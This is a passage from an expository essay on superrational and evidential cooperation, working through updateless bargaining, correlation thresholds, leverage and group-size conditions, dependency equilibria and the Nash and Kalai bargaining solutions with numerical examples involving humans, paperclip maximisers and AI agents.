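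The cake agents know their own tastes and are unsure only about the machine. Gloor extends the idea to tastes, using two brothers who share a pizza. One likes pizza more and is hungrier, but their positions could as easily have been reversed, so they might have agreed in advance that the hungrier one would get more. Johannes Treutlein makes a similar point about AI systems in *UDT is "updateless" about its utility function* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). If such agents share a decision theory and a prior and differ only in their goals, choosing as if those goals were not yet fixed would lead them to cooperate very broadly.

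This proposal restores more symmetry between agents with different goals than the other proposals do, because it removes the difference that made their inputs unequal. But the agents must have, or be able to imagine, a common starting point, and they need a way to compare the goals they might turn out to have.

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* shows how much can depend on that comparison. An AI thinks it equally likely that humans value rainbows or puppies, and whichever they value, they also care about what the AI would do in the world where they valued the other. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If the AI finds out which they value and makes that, its expected utility is 95. Planning to make rainbows in both worlds raises this to 100, because the plan has a 50 percent chance of being worth 200,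 but it leaves humans with no puppies if puppies are what they value.

A commenter replied that if the goals really don't depend on which world they are in, making only rainbows is correct because they are easier to make. That may be right for one agent with a single utility function that covers both possibilities. But for two agents with separate utility functions, the figures of 100 and 90 have no common unit, and multiplying the second by 1.25 would make "always make puppies" the best policy. Demski proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the possible goals, so that each is satisfied at least as well as it would be if the AI updated normally.

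#### Agents who already know where they stand

An agent that already knows it holds the stronger position may see no reason to adopt the earlier standpoint. Gloor doubts that there is a true original position, because even people who have thought little about the matter have a rough idea whether their values stand to gain. If I commit to the earlier standpoint because I expect to gain, my commitment is no evidence that agents who expect to lose will commit too. Oesterheld partly agrees, since he thinks agents should become updateless before they learn anything that would shift the terms of a compromise. He expects little such information in a vast multiverse, but two AI agents who meet directly may learn each other's positions quickly.

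Philosophers have long used a similar standpoint to decide what is fair. Mogensen, writing about justice between generations, imagines people who choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. They choose based on what their decision would be evidence of, not what it would cause. But a real agent who knows its position still needs a reason to decide as these imaginary people would.

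Copies of one AI model may have such a reason if they commit before the developer assigns them to competing clients, because they don't yet know whose goals they will serve. Agents from different developers may never have had this uncertainty.

### What agents gain by sharing a procedure

At the start, Bob could send any amount, and Alice didn't know which amount corresponded to her $1. Finnveden's algorithm narrows the options to amounts between $2 and $2.50, all of which both prefer to no deal, so it does more than move the asymmetry elsewhere. Alice and Bob still disagree about which amount is best, like the players choosing between boxing and ballet, who want to agree but prefer different outcomes.

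If Bob is tempted to use a version of the algorithm that picks $2.01, the corresponding choice for Alice is a version that favours her just as strongly, under which she pays only if she expects $2.49. If both reason this way, she doesn't pay. A smaller difference between their versions would do little harm. For example, if Bob thought the fair amount was the midpoint, $2.25, Alice would still expect to gain 12.5 cents and Bob 25.

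A shared procedure doesn't help in the same way when someone prefers no deal to the procedure that the others favour. Player *k* would rather nobody cooperated than have *i* and *j* cooperate without *k*. Cake player 3 would rather keep their cake than send it to whoever likes it most. In these cases, the players disagree about which procedure to use because their positions are unequal, and describing the choice more abstractly does not remove that disagreement.

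Oesterheld suggests asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly make the same decision. For a procedure, this means asking whether an agent would still choose the procedure if it had the other agent's goals and resources. Alice and Bob could both accept equal expected gains under this test, whereas *i* would not choose to exclude *k* if it were in *k*'s place. But *i* is not in *k*'s place, and if *j* reasons as *i* does, *i* and *j* don't need *k*'s agreement.

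## How much correlation cooperation needs when stakes are unequal

Alice and Bob had a range of acceptable payments only because each thought that following the plan made the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If that effect had been smaller, there might have been no payment they would both accept. How large it needs to be depends on what each gives up and how much that helps the other. The calculation is easiest when both are in the same position.

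### The threshold for equal players

Suppose cooperating costs each of two players *c* and gives the other *b*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other player cooperates given that I do, and P(C|D) the probability that they cooperate given that I defect. I expect P(C|C) × *b* − *c* from cooperating and P(C|D) × *b* from defecting, so I should cooperate when

(P(C|C) − P(C|D)) × *b* > *c*.

The difference in brackets is my evidential influence, so the benefit has to exceed the cost divided by my influence. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, my influence is 0.6 and the benefit must be more than 5/3 times the cost.

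In Finnveden's simplest case, each player can pay $1 to give the other $3. With an influence of 0.5, each expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by cooperating, and any influence above 1/3 gives an expected gain. The humans and the paperclip maximiser each give up one unit to provide two, so they need an influence above 1/2. In the twenty-player donation game, a cooperator forgoes $5 but could receive $2 from each of the nineteen others, so an influence of just over 5/38, or about 0.13, on each of them is enough.

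This rule holds only if cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. In Hofstadter's two-player table, cooperating costs $2 if the other player cooperates and $1 if they defect. The *Appendix* to Buhler's *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how this difference affects the threshold for cooperating. Alice's influence on Bob is α, the probability she gives to their decisions being linked so that they must match. She thinks an unlinked Bob would cooperate with probability Γ. If defecting alone paid $4, cooperating would cost $1 either way, and α would have to exceed 1/3 for Alice to do better by cooperating, whatever Γ was. With Hofstadter's $5, α has to exceed (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which rises from 1/3 when an unlinked Bob always defects to 1/2 when he always cooperates. Alice therefore has to estimate how often Bob would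 cooperate anyway, as well as her influence on him.

Two players with the same influence can also fall on opposite sides of their thresholds. Suppose the humans and the maximiser both use the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but the humans have the earlier utilities of 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7 for saving 0, 1, 2 and 3 billion lives. The maximiser expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 paperclips from cooperating and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting, so it should cooperate. The humans expect a utility of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 from cooperating and 0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.14 from defecting, so it is slightly better for them to defect.

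### When one side can adjust how much it gives

If a deal suits only one player, changing its terms may help. Let *d*<sub>A</sub> be Alice's influence on Bob and *d*<sub>B</sub> his influence on her. Alice can give up *c*<sub>A</sub> of her own payoff to raise Bob's by *b*<sub>B</sub>, and Bob can give up *c*<sub>B</sub> of his to raise Alice's by *b*<sub>A</sub>. Bob can also scale his help by any positive factor *k*, which multiplies both his loss and Alice's gain.

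1. Alice gains if *d*<sub>A</sub> × *k* × *b*<sub>A</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub>, so *k* must be larger than *c*<sub>A</sub>/(*d*<sub>A</sub> × *b*<sub>A</sub>).
2. Bob gains if *d*<sub>B</sub> × *b*<sub>B</sub> > *k* × *c*<sub>B</sub>, so *k* must be smaller than (*d*<sub>B</sub> × *b*<sub>B</sub>)/*c*<sub>B</sub>.
3. Some value of *k* satisfies both exactly when the upper limit is larger than the lower one. Dividing one by the other gives

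*d*<sub>A</sub> × *d*<sub>B</sub> × (*b*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>) × (*b*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>) > 1.

The fractions are the players' leverages: the benefit each can give the other, divided by what the giver loses by providing it. A deal therefore exists if and only if the product of both players' influences and leverages exceeds 1. If one player has little influence, that player's leverage can make up for it, as can the other player's influence or leverage.

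In the earlier example, Alice could turn $1 into $5 for Bob, while Bob could only transfer money. Their leverages are 5 and 1, and with influences of 0.5 the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. This is also the ratio of the most Bob would pay ($2.50) to the least Alice would accept ($2), and the transfer of $2.33 falls between those limits.

The test doesn't require a common scale for the players' utilities. Each leverage depends on the scales, because it divides one player's gain by the other's loss. But doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles one leverage and halves the other, so their product stays the same.

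Finnveden assumes that someone can adjust their help smoothly, but a lottery can have the same effect when the act is all-or-nothing. Suppose Bill values Rose's cap at 1.5 times his own, Rose values Bill's at 3 times hers, and each has an influence of 0.5. Bill should refuse a straight exchange because he would give up his whole cap for an expected 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its value, while Rose would expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the value of hers. If the plan instead has Bill hand over his cap with probability 0.7, he gives up 0.7 in expectation to get 0.75, and Rose gives up 1 to get 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Whenever the product of the two returns from a full exchange exceeds 1, as it does here (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125), scaling down the contribution of whoever would lose from that exchange produces a deal that both prefer.

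Agents A and B from the earlier worked example, who shared a partly unknown procedure, had influences of 0.48 and 0.50, so a deal requires their leverages to multiply to more than 1/0.24, or about 4.2. If each could give the other twice what it gave up, like the humans and the maximiser, the product of their leverages and influences would be 0.96, slightly too low for a deal.

### Why large groups need less

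In Finnveden's next example, the agents have much weaker influence on each other. Alice wants paperclips and lives in a world where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives in a world where a paperclip and a staple each cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she forgoes, so her leverage is 6, and Bob's is 1. If each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for cooperation.

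Now suppose there are very many paperclip maximisers in Alice's position ("clippers") and very many staple maximisers in Bob's ("staplers"). Each agent has an influence of 0.1 on each member of the other group and 0.2 on each other member of its own. Alice cares about paperclips everywhere, so the few she forgoes herself hardly matter. The main downside of cooperating is that she should then expect more of the other clippers to forgo paperclips too.

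Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of clippers and staplers, *d*<sub>AB</sub> a clipper's influence on a stapler, *d*<sub>AA</sub> its influence on another clipper, and so on. The two conditions become

- for clippers, *d*<sub>AB</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> × *b*<sub>A</sub> > *d*<sub>AA</sub> × *n*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>A</sub>
- for staplers, *d*<sub>BA</sub> × *n*<sub>A</sub> × *b*<sub>B</sub> > *d*<sub>BB</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>B</sub>

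If one side can scale its help, a deal exists when

(*d*<sub>AB</sub> × *d*<sub>BA</sub>)/(*d*<sub>AA</sub> × *d*<sub>BB</sub>) × (product of the leverages) > 1.

Here that is (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so the groups can trade although the lone pair could not.

The lone pair is the special case in which each group has one member, whose influence on itself is 1. Adding members lowers the average influence within a group from 1 towards 0.2. With *n* agents on each side, the average is 0.2 + 0.8/*n*, and the condition holds once *n* reaches 18, so the groups in this example don't need to be very large.

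The relative number of agents on each side doesn't affect how much correlation cooperation needs, because each agent's contribution can be adjusted to compensate. With equal numbers, each stapler must make between two and three paperclips for every six staples a clipper makes. If there are ten times as many clippers as staplers, each stapler must make 20 to 30 paperclips instead, or it can still make two to three while each clipper makes a tenth as many staples.

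#### Why only relative influence matters

Halving all four influences leaves the result at 1.5, since it halves both the help Alice can expect from staplers and the sacrifices she can expect from other clippers. Finnveden thinks the ratio of influences should be below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents usually have more influence on those who resemble them, but he hasn't identified what guarantees this.

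Shared beliefs guarantee that this ratio is at most 1. Each influence is a covariance divided by a variance, as it was for A and B. If everyone agrees on the probabilities, the variances cancel, and the ratio equals the squared covariance between a clipper and a stapler, divided by the product of the covariance between two clippers and the covariance between two staplers. In large groups of interchangeable members, individual quirks average out, so this is the squared correlation between the share of clippers who cooperate and the share of staplers who do, which cannot exceed 1. In Finnveden's example, the correlation between the two shares is 0.5.

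This changes how much A and B lose by having different goals. Two agents with B's goals have an influence of 0.375 on each other, and two with A's goals have an influence of 0.64. The table compares the pair A and B with large groups of agents like them. In the last row, agents share a procedure with probability 0.9 if they have the same goals and 0.5 if their goals differ.

| | Influence term | Leverages must multiply to more than |
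|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Large groups, everyone shares a procedure | 0.24/(0.64 × 0.375) = 1 | 1 |
| Large groups, sharing less likely across goals | (0.5/0.9)² = 0.31 | 3.2 |

When everyone shares the procedure, the groups need almost no leverage. B's goals make cooperation less responsive to the procedure, which weakens A's influence on agents like B and B's influence on its own group by the same factor. A deal is harder to reach if, as Buhler worries, agents with the same goals are more likely to reason alike.

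The group condition applies only when members of a group want the same thing to happen, wherever it happens. If each AI copy wants a high balance in its own account, it loses nothing when other copies make sacrifices, and its position is closer to that of a player in the donation game.

### How gains shrink when agents expect mostly their own kind

A deal may exist and still be worth very little. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calculates how the gains depend on what agents believe about one another. His model has many players of different types, where a type fixes a player's values and circumstances. Each player's utility is a sum of contributions from all the players, so with enough players a player's own contribution is negligible. A compromise then benefits a type if

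An agent expects to do at least as well by cooperating when the following holds:

(probability of the other type) × (gain from each player of that type) ≥ (probability of its own type) × (loss from each player of its own type).

These probabilities play the same role as relative influence in Finnveden's condition. A type that is sure everyone else shares its values has no one with different values to trade with.

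Agents of a rare type can still trade as long as everyone agrees about which type is rare. In one of Treutlein's examples, all players think that another player has type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 with probability 1/4. Compromise raises type 1's payoff from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to about 0.39, so the rarer type gains proportionally more.

Trade suffers when each type thinks that its own kind predominates. Treutlein considers two types that are equally common in the prior, where each gives probability *q* to another player being of the other type. Both can spend resources on either type's goals, with diminishing returns. They settle on the compromise given by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from bargaining theory that treats the two types alike here. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, the proportional gain from trade is

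√(1 + (*q*/(1 − *q*))²) − 1.

The table shows this gain and the gains from Treutlein's formula for logarithmic returns when each player has 100 or a billion units of resources.

| Probability of the other type (*q*) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains shrink roughly with the square of *q*, because as *q* falls, each type expects less help from the other and also gives less. Armstrong had already noticed this effect and called it a "double decrease". At *q* = 0.25, each type spends only a tenth of its resources on the other's goals.

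With logarithmic returns, each type spends a share *q* of its resources on the other, which is a quarter when *q* = 0.25. A type with a billion units that keeps three quarters of them retains about 99 percent of the utility it would get from spending everything on itself, and the quarter it gives away produces about 93 percent of that amount for the other type. Rich agents whose goals have steeply diminishing returns can therefore still gain a lot from cooperating when they doubt that many agents of the other type exist.

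Treutlein also considers players who are unsure whether others reason as they do. In his simplified model, this doubt has the same effect as giving those other players less weight. If the two types are equally common, but an agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a player of its own type reasons as it does and a 0.5 probability that a player of the other type does, *q* effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. With square-root returns, the gain over what these like-minded players would otherwise produce drops from 41 to about 14 percent.

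### Adding kindness and reciprocity

Agents may have reasons to cooperate besides the similarity of their reasoning, and weak reasons can add up. In *Three reasons to cooperate*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines two civilisations that glimpse each other through a wormhole. One person from each plays for their life. A cooperator runs a 1 percent risk of death, and a defector avoids that risk but exposes the other player to a 2 percent risk. He defines three quantities:

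- *K* (kindness) is how much I value the other player's survival compared with my own.
- *C* (correlation) is how much my cooperating raises the probability that they cooperate because we reason alike.
- *R* (reciprocity) is how much it raises that probability because they predict my choice and respond to it.

Cooperating exposes me to a 1 percent risk. It spares the other player a 2 percent risk, which I value at *K* times 2 percent, and it raises the chance that they spare me the same risk by *C* + *R*. I should therefore cooperate if *K* + *C* + *R* > 1/2. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 are enough together, though none is enough alone. This condition slightly overstates the case for cooperating because it ignores how much I care about the risk the other player takes when they cooperate, but these values still favor cooperating once that is included.

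Kindness belongs in this sum only because the payoffs are risks of death rather than utilities. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, the humans' utilities already include everything those people care about, so adding kindness would count it twice.

Reciprocity requires the other player to predict what I will do and to cooperate more when they expect me to cooperate. One commenter objected that people are good at predicting their friends. Christiano replied that reciprocity depends on how much the prediction varies with the decision I am still making. If a friend bases their prediction on my record, my current choice barely changes it. He therefore thinks *R* is far below 1 for an evidential agent.

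When many pairs face the same dilemma and I care about what happens in all of them, the quantities no longer simply add. Ignoring reciprocity, cooperation pays if

2 × (average *C*) × (average *K*) > average of *C* × *K*.

The right side is what cooperators give up, which is large if the players I influence most are those I care about most. Suppose half the players share my values (*K* = 1, *C* = 0.2) and half do not (*K* = 0, *C* = 0.1). If players are paired at random, the left side is 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.1, so I should cooperate. But some of that benefit comes from players who share my values helping one another. If everyone faces an opponent with the other values, I only break even, and Finnveden's condition gives the same result: (0.01/0.04) × 2 × 2 = 1.

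Christiano argues that even a poor predictor can strengthen this effect. Suppose my opponent can tell only that I belong to some set of players. My cooperating is evidence that others in the set cooperate too, and their opponents will then treat the whole set better. The benefits and costs spread across the set, so a player who cares about everyone in it may have a strong reason to cooperate. He thinks the weakest step is the assumption that opponents' beliefs about the set are accurate on average.

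### When beliefs do not match

For his conditions, Finnveden assumes that the influences, costs and benefits are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In the group version, he also assumes that all clippers are in the same position as each other, and that all staplers are too. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive some variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find.

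The two players' estimates of their influence don't have to be equal. If Alice's is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, multiplying these by leverages of 5 and 1 gives 1.2, and any payment from Bob between $1.67 and $2 suits both. But each has to know roughly what the other believes. Suppose both estimates are 0.5, but Alice thinks Bob's is 0.3. She expects him to pay at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 dollars, which is less than the $2 she needs, so she does not pay. If Bob learns of her mistake, he knows that his choice has no influence on hers.

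Disagreement about group sizes can also prevent a deal. An agent may treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common, so clippers and staplers could each reasonably conclude that their own side is larger. If each side thinks it outnumbers the other two to one, the figure of 1.5 falls to 1.5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.375. Treutlein's formulas let each type expect more agents of its own kind, but only if both types start from the same prior. He warns that without a shared prior, the gains could shrink further or the analysis could fail entirely.

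Both players must also act on their influence, which causal decision theorists do not do even against exact copies of themselves. Doubt about the other player's decision theory lowers influence proportionally. If Alice's influence of 0.5 assumes that Bob is an evidential reasoner, and she gives that a probability of only 0.7, her influence drops to 0.35. The product then falls from 1.25 to 0.875, which is too low for a deal.

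The most awkward assumption is that agents know their influence before they decide. Treutlein points out that each agent is trying to predict the other's choice at the same time, so neither can settle the conditional probabilities before choosing. For example, at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the humans with diminishing concern for lives narrowly prefer to defect. A maximiser that can work this out should no longer expect them to cooperate with probability 0.8 if it cooperates, so it loses its own reason to cooperate.

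## Choosing an outcome when the game is asymmetric

Agents whose choices are correlated strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile still have to settle on the same plan. In a symmetric game, they can all look for the best outcome in which everyone does the same thing. This doesn't work in the earlier game, where Alice and Bob get 2 and 18 if both cooperate, 0 and 12 if only Alice cooperates, 12 and 0 if only Bob does, and 4 each if both defect. Of the two outcomes in which they do the same thing, Alice prefers mutual defection and Bob prefers mutual cooperation. Several proposals extend superrationality to games like this one, but they differ on what Alice and Bob should do.

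### Doing the same thing

Tohmé and Viglizzo call an act "superrationally justifiable" if no player would get more from everyone choosing some other act. Neither act qualifies here, because Alice gets more if both defect and Bob gets more if both cooperate. The same problem arises if both cooperate with probability *p*. Alice then expects 4 + 4*p* − 6*p*² and Bob expects 4 + 4*p* + 10*p*², so Alice does best at *p* = 1/3 and Bob at *p* = 1. Both prefer any *p* between 0 and 2/3 to mutual defection, but they can't use the definition to choose among these values.

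If Alice and Bob apply the idea anyway, each assumes that the other will make the same choice. Alice then defects because she prefers 4 to 2, and Bob cooperates because he prefers 18 to 4. Contrary to their assumption, they have made different choices, and Bob gets nothing.

Tohmé and Viglizzo restrict their account to symmetric games because in asymmetric games, acts with the same name can have very different consequences for different players. In one of their asymmetric examples, Row and Column each choose *a* or *b*. They get 1 each if both choose *b*, 2 each if Row chooses *b* and Column chooses *a*, and nothing otherwise. If they must choose the same act, they can get at most 1 each. Players in a symmetric game can also miss a better outcome by acting the same way, but those players have no way to tell who should do what, whereas Row and Column can work it out from the payoffs.

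In game theory, a player's type describes what the player believes about the others' acts and types. A player with a superrational type believes that the others' acts and types match its own perfectly. Tohmé and Viglizzo allow players to draw their types from different sets, as long as an equivalence relation matches the types across the sets. This helps when agents represent their beliefs differently, but it doesn't solve Alice and Bob's problem, which comes from their unequal payoffs.

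*Similarity as an extension of symmetry and its application to superrationality* slightly relaxes the requirement on payoffs, counting two players as similar if the payoffs stay the same when the players swap places and we relabel their acts. The players choosing between boxing and ballet are similar in this sense, because "go to my favourite" describes the same choice for both. But if both go to their own favourite, or both go to the other's, they miss each other. If both must choose their favourite with the same probability, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives each an average of 0.75. If they went to the same event, even the player who liked it less would get 1. Alice and Bob are not similar under any relabelling, because defecting dominates for Alice and neither act dominates for Bob.

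### Eliminating outcomes

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends superrationality without matching one player's acts to the other's. He assumes that whatever any player did, all of them would be rational and would correctly predict the outcome. If Row had chosen differently, Column would have known and might have chosen differently too. Fourny's theory and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he distinguishes them because his relies on claims about what would have happened, not on conditional probabilities.

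His algorithm applies when players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

1. For each of a player's acts, find the worst payoff it could bring. The highest of these is the player's guarantee.
2. Eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee.
3. Work out the guarantees again using only the remaining outcomes, and ignore any act that has no outcomes left.
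4. Repeat until nothing changes. If one outcome is left, it is the "perfectly transparent equilibrium".

In Hofstadter's two-player dilemma, defecting guarantees each player $1, so the algorithm eliminates the two outcomes where someone gets nothing. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees $3, so the algorithm also eliminates mutual defection. This leaves mutual cooperation, as Hofstadter recommends, but the algorithm never uses the symmetry of the game.

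Alice and Bob's game needs only one round of elimination. Each player is guaranteed at least 4 by defecting but could get 0 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives Alice only 2, and if only one player cooperates, that player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only outcome that gives both players at least 4, so it is the equilibrium.

The algorithm can find gains in other asymmetric games, as in this example of Fourny's.

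| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom dominates for Row, and Column's best reply is Right, so players who treat each other's choices as fixed get 5 and 6. Superrational players first note that Row can guarantee 5 and Column can guarantee 3. Discarding any outcome that gives either player less leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees Row 6 and Left guarantees Column 8, so only (6, 8) survives. Both players do better than if they had treated each other's choices as fixed, even though their acts have nothing in common.

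Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome in the table is better for one player without being worse for another. But some games have none. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The first round eliminates the crash, where neither swerves. Going straight then guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so the next round eliminates all the remaining outcomes. Under Hofstadter's argument, both drivers should swerve. In a sample of 12 million games with three acts per player, 9 million had an equilibrium.

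The later rounds depend on a questionable inference. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row reasons that if Row cooperated, Column would cooperate too, because otherwise Row's cooperation would have been irrational, and Row is always rational. An evidential agent would want an independent reason to expect Column to do so. Fourny points out that his assumptions needn't be true as long as the players believe them, but an agent still has to decide whether to believe them.

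### Dependency equilibria

An evidential agent can look for shared expectations that would give every player a reason to do what the others expect. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn called these dependency equilibria. Formally, each is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which any act a player performs with positive probability maximizes that player's expected utility conditional on performing it.

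Treutlein follows Spohn in evaluating acts that nobody expects by giving them a small probability and letting it shrink to zero, as described earlier. In Hofstadter's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player expects the other to defect if they do. Mutual defection is one too, because the players may believe that their choices are independent.

Many other outcomes are also dependency equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own act. Spohn proved that in two-player games, any definite combination of acts at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended the proof to larger groups and to players with incomplete information. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

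1. Give almost all the probability to the better outcome and the tiny remainder to the Nash equilibrium.
2. A player who does their part in the better outcome expects the others to do theirs.
3. A player who does anything else expects the others to play the Nash equilibrium, and so gets at most what the Nash equilibrium would give.
4. That is no more than the player gets from the better outcome, and this stays true as the remainder shrinks to zero. (Acts that neither outcome uses need an even smaller share of the probability.)

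The theorem shows that correlation can support a compromise, but it doesn't help the players choose one. If ten outcomes are better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium, each has its own set of beliefs that would sustain it.

If Alice and Bob can only cooperate or defect, mutual defection is their only dependency equilibrium. Alice gets at most 2 from cooperating and at least 4 from defecting, whatever she believes about Bob, so she must defect. Bob then gets 0 from cooperating and at least 4 from defecting, so he must defect too.

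Alice and Bob have more options if committing to a probability counts as an act, as it does in Treutlein's bargaining model. Suppose Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates with probability *q*. She expects 12 − 10*q* and he expects 18*q*, so both expect more than 4 when *q* is between about 0.22 and 0.8. Each of these plans is a dependency equilibrium if both believe that a departure by either would lead to mutual defection.

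Some plans are wasteful even though both agents prefer them to mutual defection. If Alice cooperates 45 percent of the time and Bob 70 percent, Alice averages about 5.9 and Bob about 7.9. Both would do better if Bob always cooperated and Alice did so half the time, which would give Alice 7 and Bob 9.

### Bargaining without negotiating

Economists have long studied how to choose among outcomes that are all better than no deal. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the players could reach together and a disagreement point, the outcome assumed if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the reachable outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

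Suppose first that the payoffs are money, which Alice and Bob value equally and can transfer to each other. Mutual cooperation produces the largest total, 20. Alice does better than her disagreement payoff of 4 if Bob pays her more than 2, and Bob does better than his if he pays her less than 14. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so Bob should pay Alice 8, which leaves each with 10.

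Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive, gives the same result by a different method. They split any two-player game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. In the first part, each player gets half the total payoff. In the second, Alice gets half the difference between her payoff and Bob's, and Bob gets the negative of that amount.

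| | Shared part, each | Competitive part, Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 10 | −8 |
| **Only Alice cooperates** | 6 | −6 |
| **Only Bob cooperates** | 6 | 6 |
| **Both defect** | 4 | 0 |

The players should choose the best outcome of the shared part, worth 10 each, and then adjust for the result of playing the competitive part against each other. In the competitive part, Alice would defect and Bob's best reply would be to defect too. The result would be 0, so the coco value is 10 each.

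The competitive part matters more when one player has a useful alternative. Suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs at a beach with 100 customers or an airport with 40. They share the customers equally if they choose the same place, and Alice earns $2 per customer while Bob earns $1. They make the most in total, $240, if Alice takes the beach and Bob the airport. In the competitive part both choose the beach, which puts Alice $25 ahead of an equal split of the $240 and Bob $25 behind. Alice therefore pays Bob $55 to stay away from the beach, which leaves her with $145 and him with $95.

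Both methods need a common currency when players can make payments. If Alice's payoffs were multiplied by 10, as before, and the players could exchange the new units one for one, only Bob should cooperate, and Alice should pay him 42 and keep 78. The correlation between the players' decisions must also cover payments, because Bob could cooperate but keep the 8 he was supposed to send.

#### Without payments

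If Alice and Bob cannot transfer anything, they can still use a lottery. The Nash bargaining solution assigns a probability of about 0.51 to mutual cooperation and 0.49 to Bob cooperating alone. Alice's expected payoff is about 6.9 and Bob's is 9.2. Bob cooperates in both cases, so Alice can run the lottery by herself, without the shared random signal that lotteries often require.

The solution doesn't depend on the scales of their utilities. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by 10 multiplies the product of gains by 10 for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

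Treutlein thinks that Nash bargaining could be a focal point, meaning an option that people choose because they expect others to find it obvious too. One reason is that it follows from a few principles that many agents might discover independently:

- Nobody should end up below the disagreement point.
- The players should not pass up an outcome that would help someone and hurt no one.
- The choice should not depend on the scales of the utilities.
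- It should not depend on which player is called player 1.
- Taking away options that the players would not have chosen should make no difference.

Models of actual bargaining also lead to the Nash bargaining solution. In the best-known model, players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some risk that the talks end without a deal. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

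Treutlein considers one main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Alice could gain at most 8 and Bob 14, and each gets about 37 percent of that, which brings their payoffs to 6.93 and 9.13. Treutlein finds the solution's principles more contrived when there are many players, and reports that searches of the academic literature turn up more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution. He grants that Nash's fame and head start may explain part of the difference. Treutlein acknowledges that his argument is informal. It depends on a judgement that similar agents looking for plausible principles will find the same ones.

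Another advantage of Nash bargaining is that small changes in the game have small effects on the solution, so agents with slightly different estimates of the payoffs can still carry out almost the same plan. Suppose mutual defection gave Alice about 2 instead of 4. Fourny's algorithm recommends mutual defection if the exact figure is 2.1 and mutual cooperation if it is 1.9. Under Nash bargaining, Alice cooperates about 61 percent of the time in either case.

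### Adding up utilities

Oesterheld suggests that superrational agents could maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein supports part of this proposal with a theorem. He assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from all the agents, and that the agents can trade these off smoothly. Under these assumptions, the agents must all use the same weights to reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

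This example, based on one of his, shows why. Suppose each world that spends *r* units of resources on an agent's goal gives that agent a utility of √(2*r*). If one world spends 3 units and another spends 1, the agent gets a total utility of about 3.86. If they spend 2 each, the agent gets 4 from the same total resources. When decision-makers use different weights, some of them spend too much on a goal and others too little.

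The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the obvious choices can leave someone worse off than they would be without a deal. One such choice is to rescale each player's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1.

| | Alice, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.17 | 1 | 1.17 |
| **Only Alice cooperates** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Only Bob cooperates** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
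| **Both defect** | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Choosing the outcome with the highest sum selects mutual cooperation, so Alice gets 2 when she could have had 4 by refusing. Oesterheld suggests equalising the variance of the players' utilities, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Dividing each player's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) does this, and it also selects mutual cooperation if we count all four outcomes equally.

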